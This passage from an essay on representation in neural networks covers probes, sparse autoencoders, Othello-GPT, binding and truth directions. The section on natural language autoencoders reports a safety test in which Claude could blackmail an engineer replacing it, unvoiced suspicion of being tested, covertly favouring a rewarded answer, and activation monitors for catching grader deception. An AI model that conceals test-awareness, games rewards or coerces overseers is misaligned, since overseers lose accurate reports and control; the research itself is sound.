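An area of the brain that responds to faces might also respond to electrical sockets that look like faces. As a carrier of information, it correctly represents "face or socket". It makes an error only if a researcher assumes that its task is to recognise people. Another researcher could assume a different task, and the second grade provides no way to decide between them. The third grade is based on actual effects, as when a robot's hand closes on empty space as though it held an object. It also covers misuse,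 as when someone wearing prism glasses has usable information about an object's position but reaches to the wrong side.

A probe alone provides evidence only for the first two grades. Harding's interventions also provide evidence for the third, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a good output.

### Whether training sets a standard about the world

Harding deliberately leaves the choice of task to the researcher. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is interested in a more demanding kind of representation, in which an error must be a failure within the system's own organisation and not just a mismatch that an observer notices. Williams follows Shea in looking for such a standard in the system's training.

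Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model trained before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict how people continue the sentence, since most people still write "Warsaw".

Williams argues that the initial training on large amounts of text, called pre-training, sets only the second standard. The training algorithm reduces the loss

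$$L = -\log P(\text{actual next token}).$$

If 98 of every 100 sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw", the model does best on average by giving "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98, whatever the capital of Poland is. Petersen similarly remarks that a model that outputs "Santa exists" is wrong by human standards but may be predicting text well.

Although the whole model has the function of matching text, a step inside it could have the function of matching the world. For example, a model continuing a story whose narrator has a poor grasp of geography might first retrieve a country's real capital and then adjust its answer away from it. Just as a heart can fail while its owner survives, the retrieval could go wrong even if the model predicted the right word.

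Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, seems to contain states that can be wrong without being judgements. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers changed the model's internal state for one disc from black to white. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the state affects the model's moves as a representation of the disc would, and if a mismatch like this arose by accident, it would be an error about the board. However, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a model that tracks the board also tracks a property of the text. The experiment cannot show which of the two the state represents.

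Geography is a better test, because what people write about places often differs from the facts. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Williams proposes two ways of shifting a model's activations, one that brings them closer to the real relations between countries and capitals and one that brings them closer to the statistics of the words. If the model relies on the real relations, the first change should improve its predictions more. He stresses that for a model with only pre-training, "improve" has to mean giving higher probabilities to the words people actually write.

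Chen and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, have carried out part of this experiment. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models. When they pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates, the models got much worse at naming the country that a city is in. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. This shows that the models use these activations. But neither model had any training beyond pre-training, and Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, not against what people write. They also did not try the same thing with the statistics of city names. Cities in the same country are close together on the map and probably in the text as well, so the damage might have come from disrupting either pattern.

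Developers usually train chatbots further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. Williams thinks this training can set a standard about the world, because raters often reject an answer because it is false. Its falsehood is then part of why the chatbot stops giving such answers.

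The problem with the bacteria also arises here. Training rewards answers that the second network scores highly. These are roughly the answers that raters approve of, which are roughly the true ones. Raters who had not heard about the move to Kraków would reward "Warsaw", so perhaps the model's function is only to please them. Millikan's way of choosing between mud and magnetism does not help much, because in training, approval is not merely a means to truth. Dretske's remedy is more promising. If raters check answers in many ways, by looking them up, working them out or running the model's code, the best explanation of why certain answers survive training may be that they are true. How far a chatbot's training sets a standard about the world would then depend on how well its raters check answers.

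## Whether networks represent whole propositions or only concepts

The activation that represents "waltzes" as a verb applies one concept to one word. Most beliefs are more complicated. Believing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland means combining several concepts in a particular way, and a network might contain all of those concepts without combining them.

### Chalmers on concepts and propositions

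*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts a network uses, from propositional interpretability, which looks for its propositional attitudes. Suppose researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a network. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding that *not* is also active would hardly help, because "Don't kill humans, help them" and "Kill humans, don't help them" contain the same concepts. These examples are commands, but the same problem arises with the statement "The robot will kill humans" and its denial.

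Knowing which proposition a network represents isn't enough to attribute a belief to it either. A network that represents an earthquake as having happened might believe that it has, or might only suppose so to work out what would follow. It might also have an earthquake as its goal.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. A thought log would be a running list of a system's attitudes, which a second system would compile from the first one's weights and activations and, where necessary, from facts about its surroundings. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes infinitely many other things, such as that it is raining or snowing,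 and that it is raining or Paris is in France. Chalmers suggests logging only the active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

He wants the log to cover what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind or have contents shaped like sentences. A thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. So does a mouse with a map of its surroundings in its brain. This lets researchers ask what a network represents as true without first deciding whether it has beliefs. But Tsvetkov points out in the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires* that nobody can tell whether a network has generalised attitudes until someone states the conditions for having them.

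### Features as ideas

Much recent interpretability research has looked for features rather than single neurons (the units inside a layer), because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent several concepts.

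A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes an activation $x$ and converts it into a much longer list of numbers $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

In simplified terms, training adjusts the directions $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping the total of the $f_i$ small. Each $f_i$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and researchers work out what the feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. They don't specify the concepts in advance.

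In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Chalmers reports that around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

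This feature is much more like one of Locke's ideas than like a judgement. It presumably responds to both "The Golden Gate Bridge is red" and "The Golden Gate Bridge is not red", so we can't tell from its activation what, if anything, the model takes to be true of the bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too. That might be an error like the man's when he takes a cow for a horse, but the error would lie in applying the concept to the wrong bridge, and the concept itself would not be false.

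Some features may have propositional content. Chalmers mentions one that reportedly encodes that a piece of code is unsafe. When it is active while the model processes some code, it could mean "this code is unsafe", with the code supplying the subject, or it could just mark the topic of unsafe code. To find out, a researcher could give the model safe code with a long comment on the mistakes it avoids. The feature should respond to the comment only if it marks the topic. Other features may not represent anything. A "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters someone, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, and perhaps a model can too.

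In any case, a network could not have one feature for each proposition it might need. With 10,000 names, 200 countries and 20 relations such as *lives in* or *was born in*, there are

$$10{,}000 \times 200 \times 20 = 40{,}000{,}000$$

simple propositions, which is already more than 34 million. A network that can represent any of these must build them out of parts.

Researchers may eventually stop using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons can be understood without being decomposed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". But one of their examples is a neuron for Colorado, which on its own is no closer to a proposition than the bridge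 feature is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) also refer to concepts in *Circuits Updates* when they describe the Jacobian lens, another recent tool for reading a model's intermediate layers.

### Beakers, chests and keys

The best evidence that networks combine concepts comes from small invented worlds, where researchers know exactly which propositions are true. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses two such worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green", and so on), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms with keys, chests and doors. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is then empty, although the text never mentions this.

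The experiment had four steps:

1. Li and colleagues trained the models BART and T5 on texts from each world to predict how they continue, and then froze the weights. In both models, an encoder first reads the whole text, and each position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.
2. They wrote each proposition as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", ran it through the same encoder and averaged the activations.
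3. They took the activations at the words for the object in question. In Alchemy these were the words that described the beaker at the start, before anyone had poured anything.
4. They trained a simple linear probe to decide from these two lists of numbers whether the proposition was true by the end of the text. In TextWorld the probe could also answer "unknown", since the player might not have seen the whole world.

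The results below are percentages of new cases in which every proposition about an object, or about the whole world, came out right.

| | One beaker | All beakers | One TextWorld object or pair | Whole TextWorld state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
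| Guessing the most common state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probes clearly did better than guessing, but only by about 13 percentage points for single beakers. Complete descriptions of the world were often wrong, even though the texts were simple enough for a child to follow.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same beginning, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second being drained. They replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. No text had produced this mixture, but if the activations encoded each beaker's state, the model should now treat both beakers as empty. 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated from the mixture made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. For BART the figures were 57.7%,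 20.4% and 16.1%.

Chalmers cites the probing results as evidence of propositional content. Tsvetkov objects that a network can contain enough information to settle whether a proposition is true without representing the proposition. It might have separate features for *chest* and *key*, with learned associations between them, and the probe might combine them. She thinks interventions don't refute this, because changing one of two associated features would also change the output.

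She is right that the probe proves little about form, especially since the researchers in this experiment wrote the propositions themselves and supplied them to the probe. But the beaker intervention is harder to explain if the network has only a loose collection of concepts. The network has to connect *empty* with the second beaker and not the third, and in Alchemy the information about a beaker was mostly found at the words for that beaker. Similarly, in a card index, writing "empty" on the card for the second beaker records a complete fact with a single word, because the card supplies the subject.

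The TextWorld results support this picture less. When the probe read facts about one object from the words for another, its accuracy on single objects fell by only 2.4 percentage points for BART and 1.4 for T5. Perhaps the network spreads information about the state of a room across all the words in the description.

### The Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about Othello-GPT, the model that learned the board game only from lists of moves. Each move is the name of a square, such as "e4", and the lists never give the colour of a disc. The researchers trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were highly accurate. In the editing experiment described earlier, changing the colour of a disc in the activations also changed which moves the model produced.

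The original probes were fairly complicated, so they might have been working out the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes were enough when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black. This makes it more likely that the board is represented in the activations. It also suggests that the content is "this disc is mine" rather than "this disc is black".

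Other work suggests that the model has no general grasp of the rules of Othello. Tsvetkov mentions a proposal that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. One such rule is that if someone has just played a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then b4, c4 and d4 now count as "theirs". This limits what the model understands about the game, but it hardly shows that the model lacks a representation of the board, because the rule would be useless unless something recorded whose disc was on b4.

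It is also hard to see how the concepts could be completely unconnected. Consider a position with my disc on e4 and yours on d5, and another with the two discs exchanged. Both involve the concepts *mine*, *yours*, *e4* and *d5*. If the activations contained only these concepts, they would be the same for both positions, and no probe could tell them apart. But probes can recover which owner goes with which square.

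Such a record is more like a street map, which cannot express "if" or "or", than a set of sentences. It can be wrong about a square, so it has an accuracy condition, and Chalmers would count its content as a generalised proposition. But nothing in these experiments shows that the model can represent an "if" or an "or" about the board. So a network may contain something false without containing anything structured like the sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy".

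### How names and countries go together

Sentences about people are closer to ordinary propositions. A model that reads "Bob lives in Peru. Alice lives in Laos" has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that it does this by adding a kind of tag to the activations. Tsvetkov gives their account in symbols. If $f$ stands for what an activation contains about the word itself and $b$ for the tag, then

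$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_1, \qquad Z_{\text{Peru}} = f(\text{Peru}) + b_1,$$

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_2, \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f(\text{Laos}) + b_2.$$

The tags for people and places need not be identical lists of numbers, but they match in the relevant part of the activation. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags, the models tended to put each person in the other's country. The tags therefore affect the models' answers, as well as being readable by a probe.

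Feng and colleagues (2024) used this discovery to build propositional probes. One probe detects names and another detects countries. A binding probe then compares their tags, and the method outputs the pairs that match. To take invented numbers, suppose that the tag comes out as (0.9, 0.2) for Bob, (0.8, 0.1) for Peru and (0.1, 0.9) for Laos. Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 \quad \text{for Peru}, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.27 \quad \text{for Laos},$$

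so the method outputs that Bob lives in Peru. Unlike the earlier probes, it doesn't need separate training for each proposition, and it can find combinations that nobody anticipated. But it still works only for the few kinds of proposition that its designers chose.

Tsvetkov calls this "associative" binding and contrasts it with "structural" binding, in which the parts would form a single new representation. She argues that putting the same label on two files doesn't merge them, and that only the researchers' probe turns *Bob* and *Peru* into a proposition.

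This seems too strict. The words of a written sentence also remain separate marks on the page. They express a proposition because readers treat their arrangement as significant, and exchanging the tags shows that the model's output similarly depends on them. If later layers use the tags to answer "Where does Bob live?", the model does at least some of the combining itself.

Her other, more serious complaint is that the account includes tags for Bob and for Peru but nothing for *lives in*. The researchers know that the text is about where people live, so they can add the relation themselves. A shared tag alone would not distinguish "Bob lives in Peru" from "Bob was born in Peru" or "Bob does not live in Peru". This is a milder form of Chalmers's problem with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", because a researcher would know that the network linked killing with humans but not whether it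 was for or against killing them. The missing information may well be elsewhere in the activations, since language models usually answer such questions correctly, but these probes do not test for it.

### Whether each belief needs its own part of the network

All these experiments concern activations. Standing beliefs would have to be in the weights, but the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that they cannot be there. Their argument starts from the ordinary view that beliefs are separate from one another. A person can learn one fact while her other beliefs stay the same. She may also have two reasons for going to her office, to send e-mail and to see an assistant, and go for only one of them.

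They then trained a small network on 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, half for the subject and half for the predicate. The network's output was

$$y = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j\, \sigma\big(b_j + \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ji}\, x_i\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training, $y$ was above 0.9 for the true propositions and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network has only $16 \times 4 + 4 = 68$ connections, and all the propositions share them. No connection stores the fact that dogs have fur, and each one that helps to produce that answer also helps with others.

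The second network had the same design but learned one more proposition, that fish have eggs. Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nothing in it corresponded to the extra belief. If beliefs were separate parts, the two networks should have differed by one part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human brains work like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

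The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level. Grouping the hidden units' patterns of activity by similarity may reveal orderly differences that can't be seen in the individual weights. The three had already considered identifying beliefs with such patterns, but objected that a pattern disappears when the network processes its next input, whereas a belief remains.

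Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had helped to develop networks of this kind, defended a more geometrical view. The weights together fix one point in a space of many dimensions. The network answers correctly about dogs and fur only if that point lies in a certain region, and each further proposition adds another region in which the point must lie. A town can be both north of Lyon and east of Paris without one part of it being north and another part east. In the same way, a network can store 16 propositions without having a separate part for each. This explains how one set of weights can store many propositions, but not how one belief could be active while another was not. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed that problem with a counterexample, a network in which two representations share the same connections but only one is causally active.

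The argument rules out a simple picture in which researchers find beliefs in the weights one at a time. But it would show that networks have no beliefs only if beliefs had to be separate parts, which Chalmers denies. Two networks with four hidden units are also poor evidence about a model with billions of weights. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The change was therefore fairly local, but it was less complete than a change of belief would be, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

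### Translating activations into sentences

A thought log would contain sentences, and some recent tools produce them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first copy receives a single activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second reads only these passages and tries to recover the activation. They score the result as

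$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the recovered activation}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}},$$

so that 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. After training, their translators score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical announcement of the tool, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The translations do read like thoughts. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. It doesn't, and its written reasoning never mentions that the situation might be a test, but the translation of one activation is "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

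But the translator would produce sentences whatever form the activation had, because it has learned to do so. It wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers started its training with summaries of texts. They got these by asking another Claude model what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each text stops, a request they admit "leads the witness". In some early experiments without the summaries, the translations became garbled even as the score for recovering the activations improved. The translations can therefore carry the information without being intelligible sentences, and the form of the intelligible ones comes at least partly from the summaries.

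The errors suggest the same thing. For a text about Korean historical records, the translator's output falsely stated that the text named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, as one would expect if the activation mainly supplied the topic and the translator made up a plausible statement about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the translator could infer more than the activation encodes. They put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true.

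One experiment suggests that some propositional content comes from the activation. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers edited the translation of one activation so that even numbers were punished instead of rewarded, then turned the original and edited translations back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation, Claude gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did not simply supply the answer.

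But the edit exchanged one concept for another. Perhaps the concept of punishment makes Claude follow its instructions more carefully, whatever the punishment is for. A better test would change "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are not" to "odd numbers are rewarded and even numbers are not", which uses the same concepts in a different arrangement. Whether Claude chose even numbers at all also depended on small details of the prompt, and the behaviour did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

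Evidence that a network represents a topic can be mistaken for evidence that it believes a proposition about that topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translations to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 standard tests, more than 5% of the conversations showed signs of this suspicion, and in 7 of those 10 tests Claude never voiced it. As a control, they checked 50 ordinary programming sessions and found signs of it in two. In both, Claude and the user had been discussing how to design tests. Claude was presumably representing the concept of a test without suspecting that it was being tested.

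Other tools, called activation oracles, answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The researcher supplies the whole proposition in the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, simply rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and the oracles sometimes gave made-up answers with great confidence.

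Anthropic nevertheless considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more problems. Knowing which concept an activation represents may often be enough for monitoring. If a translation of an activation mentions deceiving a grader, someone can read the transcript to check whether the model did so, even if the activation contained only the concept of deception.

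## What probes for truth detect in a language model

A network can contain the proposition that Warsaw is the capital of Poland without taking it to be true. Researchers have therefore searched networks' activations for a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones. Several groups have found directions that sort simple statements with more than 90% accuracy. But true statements also tend to be likely, familiar and widely believed, so a direction could sort statements this accurately by tracking any of these properties instead of truth.

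### How the experiment works

A researcher collects statements she knows are true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". She runs each one through the language model and records the activation at the last token, usually the full stop, because only that position has access to the whole statement. She then trains a probe to predict her labels, "true" and "false", from these activations alone, without the words, and tests it on statements she left out of training.

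The simplest kind of probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe, hardly needs training. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and those of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Suppose that an activation consisted of two numbers instead of thousands:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
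|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (2, 3) |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (0, 1) |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (0, −3) |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | (−2, −1) |

The averages are (1, 2) for the true statements and (−1, −2) for the false ones, so $\theta$ is (2, 4). If a new statement, "The city of Lagos is in Nigeria", produces the activation (1, 1), its total along this direction is $2 \times 1 + 4 \times 1 = 6$. The probe converts this into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.998, that the statement is true. A negative total would give a probability below one half.

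### Training on labelled statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect such a probe to work. Whether a sentence is true affects what people write next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to explain that people used to believe this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to the other planets. A model that predicts text well should therefore track the difference.

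They also explained how a model could output a falsehood and still register it as false. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it cannot change those words, and few truthful endings remain. GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest.

Their dataset contained 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Accuracy averaged 71% for the best of five layers in OPT-6.7b, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. The average reached 83% with a second model.

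When shown a few labelled examples and then asked whether the statements were true, OPT-6.7b was only 54% accurate. The same classifier was also only 54% accurate when trained on activations from the older model BERT. BERT processed the same words, so this result suggests that the classifier was not just picking up obvious clues in the wording.

### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels may be of little use for questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace labels with logic. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to "Are cats mammals?", and we can know this without knowing which is right.

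Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a probe whose outputs $p$ make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

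The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This loss alone would let the probe output 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless it gives one of the two answers a probability near zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
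| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result comes from a single model.

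The probabilities are also not degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the language model is.

A more basic objection is that truth is not the only thing that satisfies the two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every way of sorting questions into two groups satisfies them equally well. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

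$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

A probe that ignores what the questions are about can reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible. "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" proves that, after a small correction to the loss formula, reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions gives another probe with the same loss. The losses therefore cannot explain why contrast-consistent search should find truth, and the method instead finds whichever yes-or-no property is easiest to find.

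These proofs don't show that a search would find such a probe in practice, since a linear probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method with distracting additions to the prompts. The method had been classifying film reviews well as positive or negative, so they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. When they instead added that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another test, with texts on various topics, the prompt described only her general outlook, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion of the texts about companies.

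Alice's opinion is a more worrying result than "Banana", because any coherent point of view satisfies the conditions. If Alice thinks that a review is positive, she doesn't also think that it is negative. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with the laws of probability. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that a statement might have, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1.$$

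A probe for "true and commonly believed" would be as consistent as a probe for "true". Requiring probes to obey more laws of logic would rule out some alternatives to truth, but not other people's consistent opinions.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The percentages below are for statements about scientific facts.

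| Layer | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, the training data also included the ordinary versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Even then, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Contrast-consistent search did no better, scoring 50% to 57% when each pair consisted of a statement and its negation. At the last layer, its probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, a clue the method is meant to remove.

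A classifier with an accuracy of 37% still carries information, because reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of 63%. The classifier had probably learned how strongly the parts of a sentence are associated. "Earth" and "orbit the sun" are just as strongly associated when there is a "not" between them, so the classifier tended to label the false negation true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by two directions in the activations. Along one of them, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, which depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), true and false statements swap sides when someone adds "not". The example with two numbers shows what follows. Suppose that the first number is the general mark of truth and the second is the one that depends on polarity:

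| | True on average | False on average |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated statements | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4). It gives an average true negation a score of $2 \times 1 + 4 \times (-2) = -6$, and so classifies it as false by a wide margin. If the researcher trains on both kinds of statement, the average for true statements becomes (1, 0) and for false ones (−1, 0). The new direction, (2, 0), classifies all four groups correctly. Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier that sorted simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy and detected more complicated, realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

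How much the polarity direction matters depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one, but by the middle layers it handled negations well. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally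 aligned.

This suggests that the network first computes something like association and then takes "not" into account. But that doesn't fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model, where the general direction should have been strong. Their model was older, and they took the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, although they had found that this choice made little difference.

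### Telling truth from likely text

A language model's main task is to predict text, so a truth direction may only mark statements to which the model assigns a high probability. Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to test this. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and probability among affirmative statements was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Among negated statements, it was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which the model assigns the highest probability is "France", which makes the sentence false.

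Probes trained on true and false statements appear to detect something other than likely text. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict, such as these negations. The probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better. In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

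The wording of the statements could also reveal which ones are true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the same datasets, without any language model. They were 97% to 99% accurate on the number comparisons. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true. A probe's 99% accuracy on these sentences is therefore very little evidence about the language model.

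But the classifiers could not apply what they had learned to another topic. When Garg trained them on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations, they were 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the probes. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement over wording that a probe achieves:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{wording}}{1 - \text{wording}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

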